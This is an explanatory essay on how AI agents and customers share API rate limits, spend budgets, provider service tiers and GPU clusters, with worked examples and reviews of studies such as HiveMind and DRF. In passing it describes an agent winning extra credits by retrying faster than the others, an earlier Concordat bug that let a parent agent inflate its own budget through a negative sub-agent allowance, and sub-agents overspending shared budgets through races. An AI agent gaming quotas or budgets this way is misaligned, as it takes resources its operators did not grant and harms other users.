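When refused requests carry no penalty, a client does better by holding its request rate than by backing off, whatever the other client does. If both hold, each gets 5 requests accepted, slightly more than if both had backed off, and the only loss is the wasted attempts. Two real clients may not split the refusals so evenly.

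When refusals count and lead to a lockout, holding benefits a client only if the other gives way. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither client chooses at random, the game has two stable outcomes, and in each, one client holds while the other backs off. Counting refusals therefore gives clients a reason to avoid a lockout, but not to share equally. That reason has to come from someone else, such as an account owner who caps each client's use.

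### HiveMind

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a small incident that led them to build a scheduler for agents. On April 15, 2026, they started 11 coding agents to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. All 11 shared one Anthropic API key and one network proxy, a program that relays traffic. Eight finished, and the other three each failed after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that poor coordination rather than a lack of capacity caused the failures, and that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

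The errors don't establish this. Two agents lost their connections and one received a 502 error, which means a relay got a bad response from the server behind it. None of the three received a 429 rate-limit error. The shared proxy or an unrelated network fault could have caused the failures, and Agyemang and colleagues don't report repeating the run with staggered starts.

HiveMind is a proxy between the agents and the API. It caps the number of requests in progress and makes the rest wait (admission control). It reads the rate-limit headers and pauses agents when little allowance remains. It adjusts the cap by AIMD, adding half a request when responses are fast enough and halving the cap after an error or when responses are slow. If at least half of recent requests fail, it stops sending for ten seconds and then tests the API with a single request. It also resends failed requests with backoff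 and jitter, so to the agent the call just takes longer.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind on a mock server, a program that imitates an API and can produce errors at random. The table gives the share of agents that died in each of seven scenarios.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Died without HiveMind | Died with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
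| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

They then switched off parts of HiveMind in the 11-agent scenario. Every agent survived when only admission control or only rate-limit tracking was off. One died without the AIMD adjustment, and seven died without retries. With admission control alone, nine of 11 died (81.8 percent), one more than without HiveMind. With the full system, no agents died in this test but two of 11 died in the main one, so a difference of one or two agents probably means little.

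Retries had a large effect partly because of how the experiment was designed. A simulated agent stops at its first unrecoverable error, and without HiveMind a single refusal is enough to stop it. In the 11-agent scenario, about 13 percent of calls fail at random. An agent that makes ten calls would then finish with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 25 percent, even if it had the API to itself. Admission control can't prevent random errors, so its poor performance on its own isn't surprising.

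Real agents are usually less fragile, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's official libraries retry requests automatically. A fair test would compare HiveMind with agents that each use ordinary backoff and jitter, but Agyemang and colleagues' published comparisons don't include such agents. They argue that separate retries would arrive together and trigger the limit again, which is a real risk when agents retry at fixed intervals. They also ran ten agents against two real model servers on local machines, where no agents failed with or without HiveMind because those servers queue requests themselves.

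The experiments support the narrower conclusion that sharing a rate limit is dangerous for agents that can't survive a refused request, and that putting a queue with retries in front of the limit removes most of the danger. They don't show that ordinary agents would fail under contention at the 72 to 100 percent rate that Agyemang and colleagues give for uncoordinated agents.

### Coordination failures and conflicts of interest

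A missing schedule and a selfish client can both cause many requests to be refused, but they need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving every agent full information and a workable plan. If any agent would still gain by departing from the plan, the problem includes a conflict of interest; otherwise, it is only a coordination failure.

Charapko (2024) describes a coordination failure in which a database that otherwise works well stops working when code on every active client runs an expensive operation at the same time, once a day. Presumably no client benefits from running the operation at the same moment as the others, so spreading out the start times would help everyone. The same goes for an organisation whose agents all begin work at nine, and for the 11 agents in the HiveMind incident, if contention was what killed them. Those agents worked for the same people,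 who had no reason to want one agent to beat another.

The example of the bucket with 20 requests is less clear when the agents have different owners. Everyone benefits from a queue that avoids a lockout, but the agent in last place waits ten seconds and would do better in first place. It could also gain by cheating. Suppose ten agents are waiting for credits that arrive once a second. Nine of them retry once a second, and the other retries ten times a second. That agent makes 10 of the 19 attempts each second and would win about half of the credits, if each attempt is equally likely to succeed. Telling it about the others wouldn't make it slow down, and might show its owner how much there is to gain. A limit on each agent would remove the advantage, and so would a queue that ignores repeated requests.

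## Dividing one organisation's quota and monthly budget

An organisation can give an agent a smaller limit to stop it from crowding out the others. But providers' controls mostly apply to groups of agents, so the organisation usually has to limit individual agents with its own software.

### Organisations, workspaces and keys

The organisation is the top level of an account and pays the bill. It can have separate workspaces, which OpenAI calls projects, for different teams or products. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, the default limit is 100 workspaces per organisation. Programs send requests with API keys. Some keys work in only one workspace, while others let the program choose a workspace for each request, but every request runs in exactly one.

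A request has to stay within the limits of both its workspace and the organisation. Administrators can give each workspace a monthly spend limit and its own per-minute limits. If they set a workspace's rate limit above the organisation's, Anthropic stores the higher number but enforces the lower one, according to its *Rate Limits API*. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a similar arrangement for money, with separate hard limits for a project and the whole organisation. OpenAI also offers spend alerts, but these only send a notice and won't stop agents running overnight.

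In Mistral AI accounts, agents with separate keys still share their workspace's rate limits, according to the company's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*. At Anthropic, only the workspace for its coding agent, Claude Code, has monthly spend limits for individual users, and one user's agents still share that user's limit.

An agent's program can sometimes use an error code to identify which budget has run out. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for a project's spend limit, the organisation's spend limit and an empty prepaid balance. If only one project has reached its limit, the others can continue.

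### Caps that add up to more than the total

Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that is limited to 40,000 input tokens a minute and caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000, plus any of the 30,000 that the first one doesn't use.

This cap protects only the other workspaces. They have no caps of their own, so together they can use all 40,000 and leave the first workspace nothing. To guarantee the first workspace its 30,000, an administrator would have to cap the others at a combined 10,000.

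In general, if L is the organisation's limit and cⱼ is the cap on workspace j, workspace i can always count on

max(0, L − the sum of cⱼ over all other workspaces),

up to its own cap. The guarantee holds only against other workspaces, because the provider doesn't promise the organisation its full limit. The table applies the formula to four workspaces with equal caps under a limit of 40,000.

| Cap on each | Sum of caps | Available to one if the rest are idle | Guaranteed to each |
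|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 15,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| None | – | 40,000 | 0 |

Capping each of the four workspaces at 10,000 tokens a minute is a hard partition, which leaves 30,000 unused when only one workspace is busy. Anthropic therefore allows the caps to add up to more than the organisation's total. Raising each cap to 12,000 lets a busy workspace use 2,000 more tokens a minute when the others are quiet, but it lowers each workspace's guaranteed share by 6,000, because the other three can each take 2,000 more.

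At 15,000 the guarantee no longer holds, but this may not matter much, because the caps allow a shortage only when at least three workspaces are fully busy. If each were fully busy a quarter of the time, independently of the others, shortages would occur about 5 percent of the time. They would be more frequent if all the agents started work at the same time.

Administrators can't easily fix a shortage by reallocating caps, because a change to a workspace's rate limits can take about an hour to apply. To lend idle capacity from minute to minute and take it back when the lender needs it, an organisation has to put its own scheduler in front of the API.

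### A budget with no refill before the reset

A monthly spend cap works like a stock that shrinks with every call and isn't refilled until the first of the next month. If ten agents share a cap of $1,000 and each spends $10 a day, the money runs out in 10 days. The table shows what happens if one or all of the agents spend at a different rate.

| Daily spending | Pool lasts | That agent's total | Each other agent's total |
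|---|---|---|---|
| All spend $10 | 10 days | $100 | $100 |
| One spends $5, the rest $10 | 10.5 days | $53 | $105 |
| One spends $20, the rest $10 | 9.1 days | $182 | $91 |
| All spend $5 | 20 days | $100 | $100 |
| All spend $20 | 5 days | $100 | $100 |

When one agent halves its use, the group spends $95 a day instead of $100, and the $1,000 pool lasts about 10.5 days instead of 10. That agent's total falls from $100 to about $53, and the other nine agents share the remaining $47, about $5 each. If an agent doubles its use instead, it gains about $82, while each of the others loses only about $9.

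If all ten halve their use, each still gets $100, but over 20 days. The agents spend $1,000 in every row, and the next month starts with another $1,000 whatever they did. Overuse changes when the agents spend the budget and how much each one gets, but not the size of the budget.

Spending the budget quickly can still produce less useful work than spending it slowly, even though it buys just as many tokens. For example, if the agents spend their last $30 on tidying up old code, they will have nothing left when the company's payment system develops a fault two days later that would take $30 to diagnose.

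One remedy is to release a thirtieth of the budget, or $33.33, each day and let the unspent part carry over. The budget then works like a token bucket that starts empty and can hold the whole month's money. Some money would be left for an urgent task on day 12, but on day 1 agents with $100 of useful work would have to postpone two thirds of it.

Unlike a depleted fishery, a spent budget can also be topped up. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams by total use on an internal leaderboard (Fortune, 2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Employees could still spend, so the company had evidently found more money. Uber's chief technology officer later said that it had also reduced its cost per token (Rogelberg, *After blowing through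 its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, 2026).

Without any cap, agents can keep spending and the organisation gets a larger bill. Mint's *When AI costs spiral* describes a company that ran up a $500 million bill in one month after giving employees unlimited access to Claude. The figure comes from one consultant, who told Axios about an unnamed client, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

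### The shared API-credit example

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a team of agents that shares a fixed daily allowance of API use. Each agent uses the API whenever this helps its own task. Together they exhaust the allowance well before it resets, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little.

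This example is hypothetical. Reid and colleagues introduce it with the words "Consider first" and don't name an organisation or give any measurements, so it shows how the failure could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

They call the failure a tragedy of the commons and say it can also occur when agents draw down a reservoir. Unlike a drained reservoir, however, the credit pool is full again the next morning.

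Reid and colleagues also place the example among failures that arise when agents act for principals with different interests, although one organisation provides the credits and seemingly owns all the agents. With a single owner, the problem is missing instructions rather than a conflict of interest. They partly recognise this when they warn that an agent may overlook the goal of preserving a resource unless someone specifies it.

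Reid and colleagues' claim that voluntary restraint doesn't work is more convincing for agents with separate owners. In the $1,000 example, the owner of the agent that held back would lose $47 of computation to everyone else. They want the shared system to enforce quotas, prices or rationing, with automatic slowdowns or pauses when total use gets too high. They also want the thresholds for these pauses kept secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy makes sense among competitors, but a single owner would probably do better to tell its agents how much is left, because it wants them to plan around the limit.

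GitHub sells a pool of this kind for Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, every licence comes with AI credits that the whole enterprise shares, and administrators can limit how much each user draws. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* explains that once the pool is empty, the customer either pays for additional use or waits for the next monthly cycle, depending on its settings.

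### Partitions, overlapping caps and per-agent budgets

Suppose again that ten agents share $1,000 for a 30-day month, but now, without limits, one would spend $60 a day and the other nine would spend $2 a day each. Each of those nine needs $60 for the month.

| Rule | Heavy agent gets | Each light agent gets | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool without caps | $769 | $26 | $0 |
| Two teams of five with $500 each | $441 | $15 in the heavy agent's team, $60 in the other | $200 |
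| Cap of $400 on each agent | $400 | $60 | $60 |
| Budget of $100 for each agent | $100 | $60 | $360 |

Without caps, the pool is empty on day 13. A hard partition between the heavy agent's team and the other team protects the other team completely, but the heavy agent's four teammates do even worse than they would without caps because they share a smaller pool with it. Separate budgets of $100 protect every agent but leave the most money idle.

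The $400 caps add up to $4,000, four times the pool. They work very well here because the heavy agent can use money the others don't need and has to stop before it takes money they do need. But with two heavy agents and eight light ones, the heavy agents take $800 and each light agent gets only $25. Caps that add up to more than the pool depend on someone correctly guessing how many agents will be heavy users.

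Borrowing is also riskier with a budget than with a rate limit, which soon refills. If one agent spends another's unused $200 on day 3, that money is gone for the rest of the month, and nobody can know on day 3 whether the other agent will need it.

Companies cap individual spending at very different levels. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm set this cap per month, although some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. At that rate, $29 lasts less than a day. A limit this low protects the company's budget, but it can also stop work worth far more than it costs.

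Limits on individual agents are hard to enforce because, as with a rate limit, several agents can check the same balance at once and together spend more than it holds. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets and found this kind of race between sub-agents in 11 incidents. He selected cases where something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common overruns are. When he reproduced the race, a shared counter without a lock allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a properly locked one never did.

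The usual solution is to reserve money before each call and return the unused part afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves calls and tokens in this way. It charges each use to the agent and to every agent above it in the chain of delegation, so a parent can't escape its limit by starting more sub-agents. But nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so the reservation has to be large. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. If $10 remains and each $1 call reserves $5, only two agents can run at once, even though there is money for ten. More precise estimates reduce this idle money but add about one to two seconds to each call.

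Another approach is to deduct a sub-agent's budget from its parent's. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, does this so that the two can't both spend the same allowance. An earlier version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by assigning a negative budget to a sub-agent.

Fixed splits also leave money with agents that finish early while others run out. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) therefore gives each team of agents one shared token budget, and calls this more generous to the team than an equal split. That seems right when the agents cooperate on one task, since no agent gains by using the tokens before its teammates do.

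An agent that reaches its limit halfway through a task may have wasted everything it spent. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found that they consistently underestimated how much more they would need to spend and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stopping early saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs. In a shared pool, those tokens would go to agents that still had a chance of finishing.

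### Allowances that expire unused

Spending too slowly can also waste a budget. If each of the ten agents in the $1,000 example spent $2.50 a day, $250 of the cap would be left after 30 days. The organisation would keep that money, because a spend cap only limits the bill, but it would have gained nothing from the agents' restraint if they had turned down work worth more than it cost.

Credits that come with a licence are different because the customer has already paid for them. During a promotional period in 2026, GitHub included 3,000 credits a month with each Copilot Business licence. A company with 100 licences would have had 300,000 credits a month. If its staff used 180,000 and the rest didn't carry over, it would have paid for 120,000 credits that nobody used. Pooling reduces this waste because someone who needs 10,000 credits can use those their colleagues don't need.

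An organisation shouldn't necessarily try to use its whole budget, because needless tasks count as use too. According to Mint, Amazon shut down a leaderboard that ranked employees' AI activity after some of them gave agents needless tasks, apparently to climb the rankings.

A better way to reduce idle money is to keep strict shares for most of the month and drop them near the end, when a heavy agent has less time to use up money the others need. In the example with one heavy agent, suppose each agent has a $100 budget for 25 days and can then use whatever remains in the pool. The heavy agent ends up with $400, the light agents get all they need and $60 is left over, the same result as with the $400 caps. With two heavy agents, each light agent gets about $56, compared with $25 under those caps. The drawback is that each heavy agent uses up its first $100 on day 2 and has to wait until day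 26 to continue.

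## How a provider shares capacity between customers

Anthropic's API limits are maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so a customer's requests can fail even when the customer is well within the limits. Other large providers sell their ordinary service on similar terms. They can do this because customers rarely use their full allowances at the same moment.

### Promising more than the machines can serve

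Suppose a provider can process 100 million tokens a minute and gives each of 200 customers a limit of 2 million. The limits add up to 400 million, four times the capacity. Engineers call this overcommitment, and airlines do the same when they sell more tickets than a plane has seats.

If each customer independently uses its whole limit 20 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, average demand is 80 million tokens a minute. Demand exceeds capacity only when more than 50 customers are active at once, which happens about 3.5 percent of the time. To rule out shortages entirely, the provider would have to cut each limit to 500,000 tokens a minute, which would leave most of its machines idle.

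However, this margin disappears if customers are active 30 percent of the time instead of 20, because average demand rises to 120 million and there is a shortage 93 percent of the time. Agents can cause such an increase because they keep working while their users are away. As with workspaces, shortages are also more frequent when customers are busy at the same hours.

The customer bears most of the risk that shared capacity will run out. In the Google Cloud guide *Don't let resource exhaustion leave your users hanging*, Melendez and Dalida (2024) warn that having a quota "does not guarantee capacity". If a customer hasn't reserved capacity and its request fails because none is available, Google Cloud doesn't count the failure toward the error rate in its service level agreement, the contract that sets out how reliable the service should be. Google loses the sale, but the customer has to deal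 with the delay and any task that stopped halfway.

### Five service tiers

Customers can pay to avoid some of this risk or accept more of it for a discount. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed providers and found six tiers. The table covers five of them, and the sixth is a GPU reserved for one customer.

| Tier | What the customer buys | Who waits when capacity is short | What rations the capacity |
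|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | A fixed amount of throughput, often for a month or more | The customer, but only for use above its reservation | Price, paid in advance |
| Priority | A place ahead of standard requests | Lower tiers first, then priority customers too | Price, then queueing |
| Standard | Tokens at full price, as available | Standard customers, behind priority requests | Queueing and refusals |
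| Flex | Tokens at a discount, often half price | Flex customers, behind standard requests | Queueing and refusals |
| Batch | Answers within about a day, often at half price | Batch customers, by agreement | Queueing |

A reservation is the closest thing to a private supply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* describes one that lasts one or three months, at a fixed price per thousand tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* measures the reservation in dollars per minute, adds it to the customer's rate limits and makes it available at peak times. A reservation of $2 a minute covers $2,880 of use a day at list prices if the use is steady. A customer that uses $4 in one minute and nothing in the next pays for an extra $2 of use, although its average matches the reservation. Agents that work in bursts will therefore waste part of a reservation or pay for overruns, unless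 there are enough of them to even out the load.

Reserved service can still fail. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Scale Tier* comes with an agreed uptime of 99.9 percent, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

Priority customers pay more per token to go ahead of others. OpenAI's *Fast mode*, which the company called priority processing until July 30, 2026, costs twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. It counts toward the same rate limit as standard requests, so customers get answers sooner but can't send more. Google's equivalent has a baseline limit for each model, such as 10 million tokens a minute for Gemini Pro models, according to Google Cloud's *Priority PayGo*. Google still gives priority to requests above that limit if it has spare capacity. Otherwise, it downgrades them to standard and charges the standard rate.

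Microsoft's *Priority processing* also warns that priority requests may be downgraded when many customers are sending them. Priority is therefore least dependable when many others have bought it, although customers don't pay the premium for downgraded requests. If everyone bought priority, they would all pay more for the same place in the queue.

Flex customers, by contrast, pay less for lower-priority service. AWS processes their requests after standard ones when traffic is high, and Google's *Flex inference* warns that a spike in standard traffic can interrupt or remove flex requests. A copy of Google's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists a 50 percent discount and a target wait of 1 to 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls one after another would wait between 50 minutes and 12.5 hours.

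When capacity runs out, OpenAI's *Flex processing* returns a 429 error without charge, and OpenAI suggests retrying later or resending the request at the standard price. Google also leaves that choice to the customer's software, to avoid unexpected charges. AWS lists multi-step agent work as a use for flex, while Google Cloud lists agentic workflows as a use for priority. The right choice presumably depends on whether a person is waiting for the result.

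Batch service suits large sets of independent requests. Anthropic lets an organisation queue up to 200,000 batch requests on the Start tier and 500,000 on Scale. But batch service is impractical for an agent that needs each answer before making its next call, because each reply may take a day, and 50 such calls could take seven weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company no longer sells new commitments for its Priority Tier, which targets 99.5 percent uptime, so only organisations with an existing commitment can use it. The document describes the standard tier's availability as best-effort.

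### Google's dynamic shared quota

Google took overcommitment further by removing each customer's fixed limit. Under the system in Google Cloud's *Dynamic shared quota* (2025), all customers of a model drew on one pool, and each got less when more were active. Google compared a 429 error to finding a rush-hour train full, where passengers have no personal ticket limit but there may be no room. It also said it might prioritize a large, sudden spike from one source differently from steady traffic.

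According to its current documentation, Google Cloud keeps the pool but gives each organisation a threshold based on its spending over the past 30 days. For each Gemini Pro model, the threshold is 500,000 tokens a minute for an organisation that spent between $10 and $250, and 10 million for one that spent more than $50,000. Google prioritises traffic below the threshold over other customers' excess traffic, and serves the excess when it has spare capacity.

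Five customers might share a pool of 10 million tokens a minute, each with a threshold of 2 million. At night, one wants 8 million and the others want nothing. A fixed limit would hold that customer to 2 million and leave the rest of the pool idle, whereas the shared pool can supply all 8 million. At noon, the first customer still wants 8 million and the other four want 2 million each, so demand reaches 16 million. Google first throttles the 6 million above the first customer's threshold, so all five can get their 2 million.

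A burst therefore mostly uses capacity that nobody else wants at the time, although it leaves less for other customers who also want to exceed their thresholds. The protection fails when traffic within the thresholds adds up to more than the pool can handle. If three more customers with the same threshold became active, that traffic would come to 16 million. Google warns that all traffic in the pool can then become slower or fail. It doesn't publish how it divides the shortfall between customers, or how far the combined thresholds exceed its capacity.

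Google has also weakened its description of the threshold, without explaining why. The June 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo* called it a "predictable performance floor", but Google now says that throughput isn't assured. A floor is hard to promise in a pool with no reserved capacity.

A shared pool also makes it harder for an agent to plan. Under a fixed limit, the agent can check how much of its allowance remains, but whether Google's pool returns a 429 error depends on other customers' demand. In *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a customer with very low use reported that about 4.6 percent of 1,987 requests still failed after up to six attempts each. The failures came in spikes on particular days, so probably most tasks finished and those run on bad days fared much worse. If the failures had been spread evenly, about 90 percent of tasks with 50 calls would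 have hit at least one. This is one customer's account, and nobody has shown how typical it is.

### Flat prices and heavy users

Customers who pay per token have a reason to stop when another call isn't worth its price. A flat-rate subscriber pays the same whether an agent works for one hour or a hundred. In terms of Hardin's pasture, the subscriber's share of the cost of an extra call is zero, so any call with some benefit is worth making until the plan's limit is reached.

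This mattered less when subscribers mostly chatted, because people can only read and type so fast. Agents removed that limit. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic as saying that some people ran Claude Code around the clock, and that one user "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each. At API prices, 99 of them use $100 worth of tokens each, and the last uses $20,000 worth. The provider collects $20,000 and supplies $29,900 worth of tokens, two thirds of them to one person. Its loss would be smaller than the $9,900 difference, if it loses anything, because API prices presumably exceed the cost of running the model. Still, the light users pay for much of the heavy user's work.

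### The limits of 2025 and 2026

On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that subscribers would have weekly limits from August 28, in addition to the existing five-hour limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reported one weekly cap for all models and another for Claude Opus 4, the most expensive model. Anthropic estimated that users would get 40 to 80 hours of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 a week. An agent running around the clock would use up that allowance between the second and fourth day.

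Anthropic emailed subscribers about new weekly limits on paid plans, and the Hacker News user tankenmate (2025) posted the email in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. Anthropic said it was introducing the limits because of account sharing, the reselling of access, and continuous use that was "impacting system capacity for all". It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of users and to make the service more equitable.

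According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing a large group for what a few people had done. The article also said that companies with long-running projects could reach the caps without breaking any rule. Anthropic said that demand for Claude Code was unprecedented and that it wanted to support heavy use, but that a few extreme cases cost too much. The 5 percent figure only partly answers the first objection, because it is based on usage in July 2025 and more people would reach the caps as agents became able to work for longer.

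On May 6, 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised API limits for its Opus models. Its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, attributed the changes to new computing capacity. Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX* reported that the deal covered all of the Colossus 1 data centre and would add more than 300 megawatts within the month. The three changes didn't include the weekly caps. If a subscriber's weekly cap stayed the same and they regularly used it up, they could work faster but couldn't get more done in a week.

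In August 2026, Google began offering companies a pay-as-you-go version of its Gemini Enterprise app alongside its fixed monthly seats, and combined usage of several of its tools into one pool per project, as CFOtech Asia reported. ITPro's *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google wanted to let agents run without hitting a token quota in the middle of a task. Paying by use removes that interruption, but the customer, rather than Google, then pays for a runaway agent.

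### Shortages and commercial reasons

A provider can limit use for reasons other than a shortage of machines. Anthropic says its API limits prevent abuse, reduce unintentional overspending and divide resources fairly, and it starts some new organisations on lower limits to prevent fraud. Of these purposes, only the fair division of resources has much to do with scarcity.

The form of a limit can suggest its purpose. A reduction at peak hours targets congestion, because it applies when customers compete for the same machines. A weekly cap counts a call at 3 a.m. the same as one at noon, so it works well for limiting what a subscriber can cost the provider but is an imprecise way to reduce congestion. It still reduces demand at busy times, and a provider may have other uses for its machines at night. The 2025 caps could therefore have served both purposes, and Anthropic's stated reasons included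 both.

The May 2026 increase is good evidence that a shortage of capacity had been keeping limits low. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said the purpose of the deal was to raise limits for subscribers. But the new limits took effect immediately, while the machines were due over the following weeks. Anthropic must have already had some spare capacity or been willing to overcommit more for a while, and competition for developers may have influenced the timing.

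Providers also compete with their own customers for capacity. When OpenAI began selling guaranteed capacity in May 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would keep enough for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, according to Quartz (2026). A provider may therefore refuse an API request because it chose to serve a different product, even if it has no machines to spare at that moment.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because providers don't publish their total capacity hour by hour, the sum of all customers' limits, the share reserved for internal work, or the number of requests refused in each tier. No one outside Anthropic can check the 5 percent estimate or work out how much of the load those users caused.

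OpenAI and Google report which tier processed a request, so customers can see whether a request sent as priority got standard service instead, but not whether it was served ahead of other customers' requests. In *We are getting a lot of 429 Errors calling the Vertex API*, one customer wrote that paid priority appeared to have no effect while many requests were being refused, and another couldn't tell how widespread the problem was until Google posted an incident notice.

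## Sharing a GPU cluster by dominant resource fairness

Providers don't publish how they divide a shortage, but an organisation that runs its own GPU cluster can choose a rule and explain it to its users. Jobs on a cluster need several resources at once, so an equal share is hard to define. Training a model takes mostly GPUs, while cleaning up a data set may take mostly memory and CPUs. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) is a rule for dividing such a mixture, and it extends max-min fairness, an older rule for a single resource.

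### Max-min fairness for one resource

Under max-min fairness, no user's share can rise without lowering the share of someone who has the same or less. Suppose four users want 10, 28, 50 and 80 of a cluster's 100 GPUs. An equal split would give each of them 25, but the first wants only 10. Splitting the remaining 90 equally would give the other three 30 each, but the second wants only 28. That leaves 62, so the last two get 31 each. *On Determining the Fair Bandwidth Share for ABR Connections in ATM Networks* (2016) describes a similar procedure for network links, which gives as much as possible to the "unhappiest source", sets that source aside, and repeats with the rest.

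The rule guarantees each of n users 1/n of the resource, or as much as they want if that is less. Users also have no reason to lie about how much they want. If the second user claimed to want 80 GPUs, it would get 30, two more than it can use. The last two users would still get 31 each if they asked for more. A weighted version can give one user, say, twice the entitlement of another.

The rule stops being well defined when tasks need more than one resource. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Both users have an endless supply of tasks and can run fractions of a task. The scheduler is the program that decides which tasks run, and the table shows how the division changes with the quantity it tries to equalise.

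| Quantity equalised | Tasks for A | Tasks for B |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Memory | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Number of tasks | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, avoided the choice by cutting every machine into identical slots with a fixed amount of CPU and memory. It then applied max-min fairness to the number of slots. But tasks rarely fit a slot exactly. In their conference talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues reported that most tasks on a 2,000-machine Facebook cluster needed about 2 CPUs and 2 GB, but some were much heavier on one resource than the other. In their experiment, too few slots per machine left hardware idle, and too many overloaded the machines. Fixed bundles such as standard virtual machines have a similar problem. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) points out that they leave some users with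 resources they don't need and others short of them.

Ghodsi and colleagues use the term asset fairness for equalising the sum of each user's shares of all the resources. This can leave a user worse off than leaving the pool for a private cluster. They test it on a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory, shared by two users. One user's tasks need 2 CPUs and 2 GB each, and the other's need 1 CPU and 2 GB. Asset fairness gives the first user 30 CPUs and 30 GB, enough for 15 tasks. With a private cluster half the size, that user could run 17.5.

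### How DRF divides a cluster

A user's dominant resource is the one for which its tasks need the largest fraction of the cluster's total. In the example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, each of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is CPU. A user's dominant share is the fraction of its dominant resource that it holds. DRF applies max-min fairness to these shares.

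The scheduler can do this one task at a time. Whenever resources are free, it picks the user with the lowest dominant share, starts that user's next task and updates the share. In the pseudocode from *CS 744*, a computing course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, it stops when the next task no longer fits. Both users here start with a dominant share of zero, so the scheduler can begin with either.

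| Task started | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 33% | 3 | 1 GB |
| A | 22% | 33% | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 44% | 33% | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 44% | 67% | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 67% | 67% | 9 | 14 GB |

A ends up with three tasks and B with two. The last 4 GB stay free because every task needs a CPU.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the result. Measure each need as a fraction of the cluster's total, and let dᵢᵣ be user i's need for resource r divided by its need for its dominant resource. For A, this gives ½ for CPU and 1 for memory. For B, it gives 1 and 1/6. If every user has the same dominant share x, together they take x·Σᵢdᵢᵣ of resource r, which can't exceed 1. The largest possible share is therefore

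x = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ dᵢᵣ.

The sum is 1½ for CPU and 1⅙ for memory, so CPU is the limit and x = 2/3.

### Four properties and why they hold

Ghodsi and colleagues showed that DRF has four properties, each of which follows from the formula by a short argument. The arguments below assume that every user needs some of every resource.

The sharing incentive means that each user does at least as well as it would with a private 1/n of the cluster. No dᵢᵣ is larger than 1, so the n users' needs for any resource add up to at most n. Therefore x is at least 1/n, which is the share of its dominant resource that a user would get from a private 1/n of the cluster.

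Envy-freeness means that no user would prefer another user's allocation. Each user holds a fraction x of its own dominant resource, and no user holds more than x of any resource, so no one could run more tasks by swapping allocations.

An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no user can do better without another doing worse. DRF keeps allocating until some resource is fully allocated. Every user needs that resource and nobody holds more of it than they can use, so giving one user an extra task would mean taking some of it from another.

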